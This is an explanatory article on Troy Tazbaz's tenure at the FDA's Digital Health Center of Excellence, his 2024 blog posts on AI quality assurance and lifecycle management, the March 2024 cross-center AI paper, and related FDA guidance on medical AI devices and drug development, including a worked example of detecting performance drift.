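# Troy Tazbaz's FDA Blog Posts and Talks on Medical AI, and the Agency's March 2024 Cross-Center Paper

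## Tazbaz's role and the FDA's rules for medical AI

Troy Tazbaz is a technology executive who directed the Digital Health Center of Excellence (DHCoE) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from January 30, 2023 to January 31, 2025. The FDA oversees drugs, biological products and medical devices in the United States, and the DHCoE works on software and AI policy within its device center. In 2024 Tazbaz published two posts about AI in health care on the FDA's website, and he also spoke and wrote on the subject elsewhere. In March 2024 the FDA's centers for biologics (CBER), drugs (CDER) and devices (CDRH) issued a joint paper on AI with its Office of Combination Products (OCP).

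Tazbaz's writing matters because he ran the office that worked on the FDA's medical AI policy while the technology was raising new problems for the agency. He told a podcast run by Surescripts, an electronic prescribing company, that the FDA had already authorized close to a thousand AI-enabled devices, which are products that meet the legal definition of a medical device and use AI for some or all of what they do. But the agency had built its procedures around products that stay the same after sale, and developers now wanted to sell software that kept changing. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content resembling the data it learned from, raised further questions about how anyone would check its answers. Tazbaz discussed these problems publicly while still working through them. Nothing he said bound companies, but his position gave them reason to listen.

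### From Oracle to the FDA

Tazbaz studied computer science and business, then worked at several startups before joining the software company Oracle. He spent 11 years there and rose to senior vice president, according to a speaker biography from the conference organizer HMP Global. In the Surescripts interview, he described helping to build Oracle's cloud business and later its health care unit. That unit set out to design an electronic health record, but the product proved very complex, and Oracle bought the records company Cerner instead.

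Tazbaz had already left Oracle when the FDA called. He recalled protesting that he had no medical background and was not a researcher, a regulatory specialist or a lawyer. By his account, the callers replied, "That's exactly what we're looking for," because the agency already employed such people and wanted somebody who knew how industry thinks. Douglas Kelly, a deputy director of the device center, later said he had helped recruit Tazbaz, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *This Week at FDA*. Bakul Patel had held the job before he left the FDA for Google. In its welcome notice, the FDA (2023) asked Tazbaz for more strategic partnerships, new regulatory frameworks for digital health and closer alignment with regulators abroad.

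The hiring brief influenced his work. When the podcast host asked about collaboration, he brought up a framework for managing AI software that his center had recently published and said "we need the industry to own that", since the FDA is not a standards organization. A critic could fairly ask whether a regulator recruited for his understanding of the vendor's side would leave too much to vendors. That concern applies most to his proposals for testing AI outside the FDA.

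### What the center could decide

The FDA launched the DHCoE in the autumn of 2020. Tazbaz described four divisions: policy staff write guidance, technology staff work out how to evaluate products, a partnerships team deals with outside bodies, and a clinical team studies how software fits into doctors' work.

The FDA's *About the Digital Health Center of Excellence* states that the center (DHCoE) advises and supports reviewers and "is not responsible for making marketing authorization decisions." Its advice to companies is informal. A developer who wants a formal view has to file a request, either for feedback from the relevant review group or for the agency's opinion on how the law classifies the product, as the FDA's *Digital Health Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains. The DHCoE also does not issue guidance on its own authority. The three medical product centers and the Office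 of the Commissioner issued the main AI guidance from this period, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Tazbaz could not clear a device or change a rule by himself, but he could shape drafts, bring people together and explain where he thought policy should go.

### When software is a medical device

Under section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body without relying mainly on chemical action or metabolism. The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* therefore tells companies to begin by writing down the intended use (the general purpose) and the indications for use (the disease and the patients). The test is the same whether or not the software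 contains AI. FDA training material warns that labeling or promotion alone can bring a product under the definition. For example, a program sold to diagnose an irregular heartbeat is a device, but much the same program sold to track heart rate for fitness may not be.

Congress also excluded software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping electronic patient records, storing or displaying data, and giving clinicians certain limited kinds of decision support. A hospital can therefore use a good deal of AI that the FDA never reviews.

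For software that does count as a device, the route to market depends on risk:

- Most moderate-risk devices need 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.
- A novel device of low to moderate risk, with no such predecessor, can go through De Novo classification.
- Most high-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA).

Most of the lowest-risk devices are exempt and reach the market without any FDA review.

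The FDA reviews AI that helps develop a drug differently from AI that is itself a medical product. FDA reviewers judge a program that reads scans for tumors by how well it performs, because the program is the product. When a drug company uses a model to help develop a new medicine, the medicine is the product, and reviewers need to know whether they can trust the evidence the model contributed. Patients and doctors may never use the model. The FDA has therefore published separate draft guidance for AI in drug and biologic development, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device*. The March 2024 paper covers both kinds of AI, though Tazbaz's own responsibilities were for devices.

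### Locked models, adaptive models and planned changes

The FDA drew the central technical distinction, between locked and adaptive algorithms, in a 2019 discussion paper called *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*. A locked algorithm does not change with use and gives the same result every time it receives the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process. It first learns, for example from new cases added to its training data, and then updates, when the new version goes into use. The same scan may therefore produce different results before and after the update.

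A locked model can still be a product of machine learning; its developer stopped the learning before sale. Even though the model stays the same, it can undergo performance drift, a change (usually a decline) in accuracy as patients, equipment or practice change.

In the podcast interview, Tazbaz grouped adaptive software with generative AI, describing both as adapting to new information or to the way people use them. But being adaptive and being generative are separate properties. A developer can freeze a generative model so that use never changes it, and the model may still word its answer differently when asked the same question twice. It then meets only half of the 2019 definition of "locked", so the older vocabulary fits chatbots poorly.

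Under the ordinary rules, a maker who significantly alters an authorized device must go back to the FDA for review. According to the 2019 paper, many AI updates, especially retraining on new data, would probably fall under that rule, so a company that retrained its model every few months would face a review each time. To address this, the FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. If the FDA authorizes both together, the maker may later carry out the described changes without a new submission. Agency staff explained the plan's three parts in a webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). A description of modifications lists what will change. A modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with passing criteria fixed in advance. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change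 and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's examples, reported by Healthcare Dive, is an intensive care program that reads a patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. Its maker obtains a PCCP for retraining the model to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity. If the maker collects more data, retrains the model and shows in the agreed tests that false alarms have fallen significantly, it can release the new version, update the label and tell users without another submission. If the maker also finds that the model can now predict instability before it begins, it has to return to the FDA, because the original device could not do this and so the plan does not cover it.

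A PCCP is optional, and the FDA recommends keeping its list of changes short and specific. In principle a plan can include automatic updates within set limits, but Jessica Paulsen, the device center's associate director for digital health, said in November 2024 that the FDA had not yet authorized any adaptive AI-enabled device. The plans authorized up to then let makers replace one locked version with another.

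Tazbaz inherited the FDA's *Action Plan* (2021) for AI-based medical software, which responded to comments on the 2019 paper. The agency planned to write guidance on change plans, encourage good machine learning practice, make devices more transparent to users, support research on detecting bias and testing robustness, and help pilot the monitoring of devices in real use. It aimed to publish the draft guidance on change plans in 2021 but did not do so until April 2023, about two months after Tazbaz arrived.

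Good Machine Learning Practice is the FDA's name for a set of sound practices for building medical AI, in areas such as data management, training, evaluation and documentation. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator jointly published ten guiding principles for it. The principles were meant to inform later standards and are too general to specify which tests a developer should run or what scores to reach.

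### Which documents bind anyone

FDA documents on AI look alike but differ greatly in legal force. Laws are binding, whereas even final guidance contains recommendations and carries the agency's standard notice that it does "not establish legally enforceable responsibilities," as in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2019). Final guidance still matters a great deal in practice because it describes what the agency recommends that companies include in a submission.

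| Kind of document | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Binds companies and the FDA | Section 515C, which allows change plans for devices |
| Final guidance | Recommends; ready for use | Guidance on change plans for AI-enabled devices |
| Draft guidance | Proposes recommendations and invites comment; not yet for use | January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices |
| Discussion paper or action plan | Floats ideas or announces intentions | 2019 discussion paper; 2021 action plan; March 2024 joint paper |
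| Blog post | Explains or argues in an official's name | Tazbaz's two posts of 2024 |
| Talk or interview | Gives an official's spoken view, sometimes known only from press reports | Tazbaz at an industry conference, October 2024 |

In August 2024, the FDA proposed guidance on change plans for all devices. At the January 2025 webinar, its staff said that the draft was not for implementation, but that companies could submit such plans anyway because the law, section 515C, was already in effect. The FDA said that its 2019 discussion paper was not even a draft guidance. Blog posts and talks rank lower still, since neither is a step in issuing guidance. Almost everything Tazbaz said or wrote under his own name falls in the bottom two rows, and the March 2024 paper is just above them.

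A document without legal force can still have influence, though. The FDA floated the change plan in 2019 and authorized a first device with one in February 2020, a program that guides users through a heart ultrasound. Congress did not give the agency express authority for such plans until December 2022, so an idea from the lower half of the table reached a product almost three years before the statute. Tazbaz's posts need the same check against what the FDA and the industry later did.

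### Resignation and a change of name

Tazbaz announced his departure on LinkedIn on January 31, 2025, his second anniversary at the agency, and left immediately. He thanked the FDA's leaders for taking a chance on him and for tolerating "a bit of unconventionality". Fierce Biotech's *FDA digital director Troy Tazbaz departs the agency* quoted the post at length. In the post, he argued that "the true transformative power of AI does not lie in any single product". He thought its value lay in forcing health care to rethink its habits, and predicted that "process innovation will be as important as product innovation". He had argued much the same on the podcast, where he hoped that AI's need for data would push the industry to finally fix its incompatible record systems.

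Tazbaz gave no reason for leaving in the passages that the trade press quoted. President Trump had taken office eleven days earlier and, as MedTech Dive reported, had already rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Citeline's *Digital Health Head, AI Leader Tazbaz Leaves US FDA* counted him among several senior officials to resign during the transition. Sonja Fulmer took over as acting director and then left the FDA later in 2025, according to the law firm Venable. Tazbaz returned to industry as chief strategy officer of Aligned, a data center company.

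An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", and the FDA (2026) adopted the new terms on November 16. They cover the same technologies, so a program that flags irregular heartbeats now counts as Super Intelligence on the agency's website. Older documents remain in effect as written, and the change places no new duty on companies.

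## The March 2024 paper and what came of its four priorities

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products* (2024) is a short paper on how the agency's medical product centers planned to coordinate their work on AI. CBER, CDER, CDRH and OCP issued it under their own names, not Tazbaz's, on March 15, 2024, alongside a letter from FDA commissioner Robert Califf.

The law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA Publishes White Paper on Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products* (2024), interpreted the paper as the FDA's preliminary response to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order directed the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, to develop a plan for the responsible use of AI. The centers took their definition of AI from the order, which describes it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet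 objectives set by people.

### Why the centers wanted a common approach

The centers acknowledged in a footnote that AI usually only helps to develop a drug but may be part of a device itself. They face many of the same technical problems, although this difference could justify separate rules. For example, a model trained on data from unrepresentative patients can produce wrong predictions about a drug's side effects or misread a scan.

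Combination products, which join a drug or biologic with a device, make it harder for the FDA's centers to keep separate rules. One example in the FDA's later guidance on change plans is an optical imaging system packaged with an imaging drug. If the drug and device centers disagreed about what counts as adequate testing, the maker of such a product might have to satisfy both. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, suggested in *FDA Publishes New Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products White Paper* (2024) that OCP's involvement was perhaps a tacit admission that the FDA's biggest practical problem with AI was deciding which center had jurisdiction.

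The centers proposed a risk-based framework, in which the FDA asks for more evidence where a mistake could do more harm. They wanted principles and testing methods that would work across AI applications and that each center could tailor to its own products. They also wanted developers to manage a model from design and data collection through deployment, monitoring and maintenance. They promised common approaches only as far as feasible, as the law firm Covington noted in its summary.

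### The four priorities

The centers' first priority was collaboration. According to the list of actions printed in the trade publication Medtec China, they planned to ask interested parties about transparency, explainability (how well people can understand why a model gave its answer), governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality assurance. They also planned to promote education for regulators, health professionals, patients, researchers and industry, and to keep working with regulators abroad on common standards.

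The international work has produced ten guiding principles for good AI practice in drug development, which the FDA published in January 2026. CDER and CBER officials wrote them with the European Medicines Agency, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The FDA had developed its earlier principles for machine learning in devices separately, with Canadian and British regulators.

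The second priority was to develop regulatory approaches that support innovation. The centers promised to watch for new trends and knowledge gaps, including in the applications they receive. They would support research on how to evaluate algorithms, reduce bias and keep models reliable when clinical conditions change. They would build on existing work, such as the 2021 action plan for device software and a 2023 discussion paper on AI in drug development. Their most specific promise was to issue three guidance documents: a final one on PCCPs (plans for later changes to a device), a draft on AI-enabled devices, and a draft on AI in decisions about drugs and biologics.

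Standards, best practices and tools made up the third priority. The centers said they would:

- refine their criteria for judging whether a use of AI is safe, responsible and ethical
- identify good ways to monitor the long-term safety and real-world performance of AI-enabled products
- explore how developers should document that their training and test data suit the purpose and represent the target population
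- develop a framework for quality assurance of AI tools, with continued monitoring

Progress on monitoring has been slow. In late 2025, more than a year and a half after the centers promised to identify best practices, the FDA was still asking the public such basic questions as which performance measures to use, where the data should come from and what should trigger a response when a device's performance changes. Comments closed on December 1, 2025, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*.

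The fourth priority was research on evaluating and monitoring AI, for which the centers planned to support three kinds of demonstration project. One kind would show where bias enters during development and how to address it. A developer can introduce bias by collecting data from too few hospitals, labeling cases inconsistently, or choosing a cutoff that works well for only some patients, and each mistake needs a different remedy.

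Another kind of project would examine health inequities and whether data represent the people a product is for. For example, a drug company might use AI to find trial participants. If the model was trained mainly on data from patients at large city hospitals, it may overlook suitable people elsewhere, and the company would learn less about how the drug works for them.

The remaining projects would monitor AI tools used in product development to check that they continue to meet standards and perform reliably. Long-term monitoring of products already on sale belonged to the third priority. The centers did not say how many projects there would be or set a deadline for any of this research, so outsiders cannot easily judge their progress.

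### The three guidance documents

The FDA published all three documents, slightly behind schedule. King & Spalding traced them to guidance agendas the centers had already published. CDRH had listed two for the fiscal year ending in September 2024, and CDER the third for calendar year 2024. The final PCCP guidance came out on December 4, 2024, and both drafts followed in January 2025.

The PCCP guidance changed little between the draft and the final version. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the FDA largely kept the required parts of a plan and the kinds of change it would accept. The most noticeable difference was the title, which now referred to AI generally instead of only machine learning.

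The guidance covers AI-enabled devices and the device part of device-led combination products. The FDA reissued it in August 2025, and that version is the current final guidance. CDRH has separate guidance on change plans for all devices, which it hoped to finish in 2026, according to Scott, Prebula and Kontos in *AI as health care*.

The FDA's draft for drugs and biologics, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), applies when a company uses AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company might use a model to reduce the number of animal studies, predict how the body will process a drug, sort reports of side effects or choose manufacturing conditions. The draft does not cover drug discovery or office tasks such as writing a submission, so long as those tasks do not affect patient safety, drug quality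 or the reliability of a study.

Under the draft, the company should establish that a model is credible for its particular "context of use", meaning the model's exact role in answering a question. The FDA recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, including how to describe the model, its data, its training and its evaluation.
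5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and explain any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Suppose a company wants a model to predict which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. If the model alone decides, a wrong prediction could send home someone who then has a life-threatening reaction, so the model's risk is high and the company needs strong evidence that it works. If doctors examine every participant anyway and use the prediction only as a prompt to look more closely, the company may need less evidence.

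The FDA took the ideas behind the first three steps from an engineering standard for physics-based computer models of medical devices, which it already recognized for device reviews. CDER prepared the draft with CBER, CDRH, OCP and three other parts of the agency, including the office responsible for inspections. The FDA's approach to drugs now draws on a method from device regulation, which is good evidence that the centers have learned from each other.

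The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, which has advised the FDA on AI, said that researchers and practitioners had received the draft well, but it asked the agency to clarify which risks it meant, according to *Stakeholders seek clarity*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The institute thought the section on scope implied a broad view of risk, while the examples focused on harm to patients and neglected harm to the evidence. The distinction matters because a model can pose no direct danger to anyone in a trial and still lead the FDA to approve a drug that does not work.

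In mid-2026, about a year and a half after publishing the document, the FDA still listed it as a draft. CDER had received more than 800 comments on its 2023 discussion paper and had reviewed over 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, so it had enough material to work from.

### The February 2025 revision

The FDA revised the March 2024 paper in February 2025, the month after President Trump took office. The agency's page on AI in drug development records the revision but gives no reason for it.

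Health equity is a plausible one. When the FDA announced the original paper, it named health equity among the paper's aims, and the centers promised to draw on "ongoing diversity, equity, and inclusion efforts" in their research. In early 2025, MedTech Dive reported, the agency removed web pages on diversity, gender and health equity, including one that described research on measuring AI bias. The FDA restored that page in February under a court order, with a disclaimer attacking its supposed content about gender, though the page did not substantively discuss trans issues, according to Medtech Insight's *AI Bias Page, Health Equity Discussion Paper Back On FDA Site*.

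The FDA may also have wanted to remove references to Executive Order 14110, which Trump had rescinded. But that would not easily explain why it revised its 2023 discussion paper on drug development in the same month, because that paper came out five months before Biden issued the order.

The FDA's draft for drugs and biologics treats representative data as necessary for reliable evidence. Under the draft, a company should have enough suitable participants, or enough data from the relevant manufacturing process, for the model's intended purpose. The FDA's interest in representative data therefore did not depend on the language of equity, whatever the agency changed in the March 2024 paper.

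### Did the paper commit the FDA to anything new?

Faegre Drinker found that the paper reinforced existing policy and stated no new FDA position. King & Spalding found no specific regulatory or policy details on how the agency would pursue its four priorities. Both readings are fair, because the paper's firmest commitments were the three guidance documents, and these were already on the centers' agendas, so the FDA would probably have issued them anyway.

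The paper was still useful as a public list of commitments. Companies could see which documents to expect and prepare their comments, and anyone could later compare the promises with the results. That comparison is easy for guidance, which has a title and a publication date, but much harder for promises to "support" research or "explore" best practices, because the FDA could claim to have kept them after doing very little. The paper would have been more useful if the centers had attached a deadline or an intended product to each research promise.

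### Gaps in the public record on devices

Later research suggests that the centers had identified a real problem. Abulibdeh, Celi and Sejdić (2025), in *The illusion of safety*, reviewed public FDA documents on AI-enabled devices to assess how open and rigorous the evidence was. They found that many tools had not been clearly shown to provide clinical benefit or to work across different settings. Details of testing procedures, the patients used for validation and efforts to reduce bias were often missing. They also reported inconsistencies in how the FDA categorizes and authorizes such products.

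These findings relate to the centers' promises on bias and documentation, but the article is closer to an argued perspective than a systematic survey. Abulibdeh and colleagues do not say how many devices they examined, how they selected them or what share lacked each detail. A gap in a public document also does not prove a gap in the FDA's review, because companies submit confidential material as well. And because the article looks back over devices authorized to that point, it cannot show whether documentation improved after March 2024.

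Abulibdeh and colleagues worry particularly about algorithms that continue learning after sale. The FDA had authorized no adaptive devices as of November 2024, so this was largely a concern about future products. But their case for monitoring also applies to locked models, whose performance can drift. They want the FDA to require monitoring after sale, disclosure of training data and tests across demographic groups. In these areas, the March 2024 paper offered research and best practices, which companies could ignore.

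### How consistent the agency has become

The centers now issue AI guidance together, but companies' experience of the rules still differs from center to center. In *A former AI regulator, now in industry, says biopharma is reading FDA's guidance wrong*, Trang (2026) interviewed Tala Fakhouri, who helped write the draft for drugs and biologics while at CDER. Fakhouri left the FDA in the summer of 2025 and now advises drug companies at Parexel, a contract research organization.

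In one of Fakhouri's examples, a drug company uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate code from one programming language to another. The FDA's software validation rules, last updated in 2002, require the company to show that the tool works in a repeatable way. Companies used to do this by keeping screenshots of every click. This makes little sense for generative AI, because its answers vary. Fakhouri called the practice "insane", but company lawyers often recommend it as a precaution.

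CDRH has issued newer guidance that lets companies match their checks to the risk involved, but CDER and CBER have not. Two companies using the same AI tool for similar work could therefore find different FDA advice depending on whether they make drugs or devices. The March 2024 paper was supposed to reduce this sort of inconsistency.

Fakhouri also said that in the FDA's drug work, some divisions are more cautious than others about new digital technology in trials, even when it poses no greater risk, and that inspectors do not always follow the policies other staff have written. Companies then do unnecessary work to protect themselves. She thought it helped when inspectors took part in writing policy, as they did for the 2025 draft. She has also urged former colleagues to publish more worked examples.

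This is one former official's account, and her employer benefits when companies need help interpreting FDA policy. She also acknowledged that the agency had deliberately left its guidance flexible, so some of the confusion she now sees results from choices she took part in. But the difference between the centers' software guidance does not depend on her judgment.

Staff losses could make consistency harder. The FDA's 2025 job cuts eliminated the policy office in CDER's Office of New Drugs, which had helped ensure that staff knew about and applied new guidance. Fakhouri argued that inexperienced reviewers and inspectors tend to be more cautious because they have less basis for deciding which problems matter. CDER created an AI Council in 2024 to coordinate its AI policy and its own use of AI, but the council is responsible for consistency only within that center.

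Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and the FDA's chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had also left by July. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quoted Fakhouri as saying it was unclear who now governed AI work across the agency. Much of that work concerned the FDA's own use of AI, such as a language model that helps staff write and summarize reports, so it affects product rules indirectly.

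The FDA later made the acting directors of CDER and CBER permanent and named a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. The two centers most responsible for finishing the drug guidance therefore have permanent directors, but the agency has no permanent commissioner. Kyle Diamantas, acting commissioner since Makary left, resigned effective December 4, 2026, as Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. Sara Brenner replaced him, also in an acting role. The White House had withdrawn a nominee for the permanent post in November, and some analysts expect the FDA to go without a full-time commissioner for the rest of Trump's term, according to Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*.

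## The two blog posts on quality assurance and the AI lifecycle

Tazbaz published his first FDA blog post, *The Promise Artificial Intelligence Holds for Improving Health Care*, in June 2024, three months after the cross-center paper. MedTech Dive noted that it came less than a week after the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued principles on making machine learning devices transparent to users. Tazbaz argued that the health care sector should agree on how to check the quality of medical AI, and that the checking should continue after a model goes into use.

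### The case for shared quality assurance

Tazbaz wanted the sector to adopt common standards and best practices for developing AI, and frameworks for managing its risks. Developers would match the quality and suitability of their data to the model's purpose and to the harm a mistake could do. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs needs more carefully checked data than one that predicts how busy a clinic will be.

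He also wanted developers to tell users, including patients, how they had trained, deployed and managed a model, and to explain its reasoning. He called for continuous monitoring before, during and after deployment, so that people could find problems with the data before the model's performance became unsatisfactory.

The post was short on detail, but Tazbaz promised that the FDA would expand on four topics in later publications:

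- standards and practical tools for developing AI
- laboratories that would check the quality of models
- openness about how models work and who answers for them
- ways for health care organizations to manage the risks

An advantage of a voluntary approach is that it can reach beyond the FDA's authority. Hospitals use many AI tools that are not legally devices, and a standard that developers and hospitals agreed on could cover those too. But nobody would have to follow it, and Tazbaz did not explain why a company would accept the cost of more testing if its competitors refused.

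His request that developers communicate a model's reasoning is also hard to meet. The FDA later acknowledged, in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, that many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not match any plausible biological mechanism. A developer can still tell users what data went into such a model and how well it performs on different patients, which may be more useful than a doubtful explanation.

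### The seven phases

Tazbaz wrote the second post, *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care*, with John Nicol, a digital health specialist at the DHCoE. It was out by August 5, 2024, when McCarty (2024) reported on it in *US FDA sounds off on AI life cycle management principles*. The post starts from ordinary software engineering. Since the 1960s, engineers have managed software in stages, from planning and design through testing and maintenance to retirement. DHCoE staff had reviewed early AI standards and found that they often covered the lifecycle in general terms but lacked specifics. The staff therefore mapped the traditional stages onto AI development and called the result the AI lifecycle (AILC).

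The AILC diagram has seven phases arranged in a wheel, so the last leads back to planning. The table gives a few of the considerations that the FDA's *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations* lists for each phase. The right-hand column follows an invented company that is developing software to flag urgent chest X-rays so that radiologists read them first.

| Phase | Some of its considerations | Invented X-ray example |
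|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Problem definition; evaluation metrics | The company chooses the share of urgent cases caught as its main measure |
| Data collection and management | Data suitability; labeling and annotation | It gathers X-rays from several hospitals, and radiologists mark the urgent ones |
| Model building and tuning | Model selection; robustness and generalization | It compares several models on images from different X-ray machines |
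| Verification and validation | Validation strategies; error analysis | It tests the chosen model on 200 new urgent cases. The model catches 180, and staff study the 20 misses |
| Model deployment | Integration; versioning; documentation and training | A new hospital connects the software to its imaging system and trains its radiologists |
| Operations and monitoring | Drift detection; incident response | The hospital replaces its X-ray machines, and staff notice that the new images look different |
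| Real-world performance evaluation | Comparison with baseline; error analysis | Radiologists confirm the next 100 urgent cases and find that the model caught 81 |

Risk management and cybersecurity apply to every phase. During planning, the company in the example would have to consider what happens to a patient whose urgent X-ray stays at the back of the queue. Later, it would have to protect the link between its software and the hospital's network.

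Tazbaz and Nicol suggested using the diagram as a "playbook". A developer could take one consideration, such as data suitability, and look for the standards, measurements and tools that apply to it. These might include a measure of how well the data cover the patient population and software for detecting bias. Tazbaz and Nicol hoped that others would turn the concept into a full checklist for developers and a systematic way of evaluating standards.

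### Telling drift from chance

In the invented example, the software caught 90% of urgent cases in validation but only 81% after the hospital changed its machines. The drop suggests performance drift, but some or all of it could be chance, because both figures come from samples. Another 100 urgent cases would give a somewhat different result even if nothing had changed.

The standard error measures how much a result tends to vary by chance. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 2.12 percentage points for the validation result and 3.92 for the hospital's. The standard error of the difference is √(2.12² + 3.92²), or about 4.5 points, so the 9-point gap is about two standard errors. By the usual convention, this is just enough to suggest a real decline, but the decline could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 18 points.

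A site needs many confirmed cases to get a clearer result. With only 25 urgent cases after the change, the same 9-point gap would be about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 400, it would be about 3.1, which is hard to dismiss as chance. If 5% of the hospital's chest X-rays were urgent, staff would have to go through about 2,000 of them to find 100 urgent cases. They could not check only the X-rays the software had flagged, because the missed cases are among the rest.

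A company that ran this check at 100 hospitals would also expect one or two to show a decline this large by chance. Even a real difference would not prove that the new machines caused it, because the validation cases came from other hospitals and the software may never have reached 90% at this one. To find out, the hospital would need its own results from before the change.

Staff can check the images much sooner, since a change in brightness or contrast may show up on the first day. Such a change is only a warning, because the software may read the new images just as well. A sensible hospital would use the quick check to decide when to begin the slow one. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a journal article that Tazbaz co-wrote, also called for repeated local monitoring.

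### Weaknesses in the lifecycle post

The AILC diagram contains more than 60 considerations but no metrics, thresholds or duties. A developer learns from it that drift detection matters, but not how to measure drift, how large a decline is acceptable or how many cases to check. It also doesn't divide the work between developers and hospitals, though each has information the other needs. In the X-ray example, the hospital knows that it has bought new machines, and the company knows how the software works. Tazbaz and Nicol presented the AILC as a concept for others to refine, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished standard, but the details they left to readers are the hardest part to work out.

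The diagram also omits retirement, the last stage of the ordinary software lifecycle. An AI model can become unsafe to use while the software around it still works, so developers and hospitals need to decide in advance when to switch the model off. The diagram does include incident response, but that covers only part of the decision.

Tazbaz and Nicol made a more basic mistake when they described AI applications as "designed to continuously learn and adapt in real-world health care settings". The FDA's database listed about 950 AI-enabled devices in August 2024, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. In December 2024, MedTech Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were locked, consistent with what Jessica Paulsen of the FDA had said in November.

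The mistake matters because a hospital that worried only about self-modifying software might assume that a locked model needed no monitoring. In the X-ray example, the danger comes from changes in the images while the model stays the same.

The post was supposed to focus on generative AI, but the diagram fits conventional prediction models better. The diagram's considerations include feature engineering (choosing which measurements to give a model) and cross-validation (testing a model on different portions of the data in turn). None specifically concerns a chatbot that invents a symptom or gives different answers to the same question. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that used generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

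Tazbaz and Nicol ended by promising that their next post would discuss access to high-quality data. No such post seems to have appeared before Tazbaz left the agency in January 2025. The FDA did publish detailed advice on data that month, but it covered what makers should document, not how they could get the data, which is a particular problem for small companies without hospital partners.

### The January 2025 draft guidance

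The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued on January 7, is the draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that the centers had promised in March 2024. It is 67 pages long, according to RAPS. The FDA said in its press release that, if finalized, the draft would be the first guidance to cover such devices comprehensively throughout their lifecycle.

The draft was already on the device center's agenda when the blog posts appeared, so it did not simply grow out of them. The agency moved it to the next year's list after missing its deadline, as King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains. The FDA had also promoted a total product lifecycle approach to devices long before Tazbaz wrote about one.

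The posts still have clear connections to later FDA documents. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA's November 2024 briefing paper for its advisers, has a section called "A Lifecycle Management Approach to AI", which is almost the title of the second post. When the FDA published the draft guidance, it specifically asked for comments on how well the draft aligned with the AI lifecycle, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The draft also directs questions about devices to the DHCoE. The posts are best understood as an early public explanation of an approach the agency was already developing.

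The draft turns many items in the diagram into specific requests for evidence. The FDA warns that a model can learn features of a particular scanner or hospital instead of signs of disease. For instance, if all the sick patients in a dataset were scanned on one machine, a model could score well by recognizing the machine. Testing on data with the same flaw will not reveal the problem. The FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that makers keep the test data away from the people building the model. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation.

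Makers should also explain how they established the correct answer for each case. If clinicians decided which X-rays were urgent, the FDA wants to know how many took part, what their qualifications were and how often they disagreed. It asks for a description of the model detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* remarked on how much detail the agency expected about data management. The AILC diagram is much less detailed.

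The FDA recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, which show the range of values consistent with the test results, and separately for different patient groups, clinical sites and types of equipment. The maker should set the criteria for success before the study and justify them clinically. When software helps clinicians interpret images, the main test is usually a reader study, which compares how clinicians perform with and without the software. A model that performs well alone may not help if clinicians ignore its correct warnings.

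These recommendations would have helped the hospital in the X-ray example. The company would have tested the software on different types of machine and listed the compatible ones on the label. The hospital could then have checked the list before buying new equipment. If safe use depends on the user monitoring the software, the label should also explain how to monitor it.

The draft is much weaker on what happens after sale. The FDA describes a good monitoring plan as one that tracks the model's performance and possible causes of decline, such as changes in patients, corrupted data or different behavior by users, and that sets out how the maker will respond. But whether the maker has to submit a plan depends on the route to market:

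- For 510(k) clearance, the FDA generally does not require one unless it is already a condition for that type of device.
- For De Novo classification, the FDA may make a plan a requirement for the new device type.
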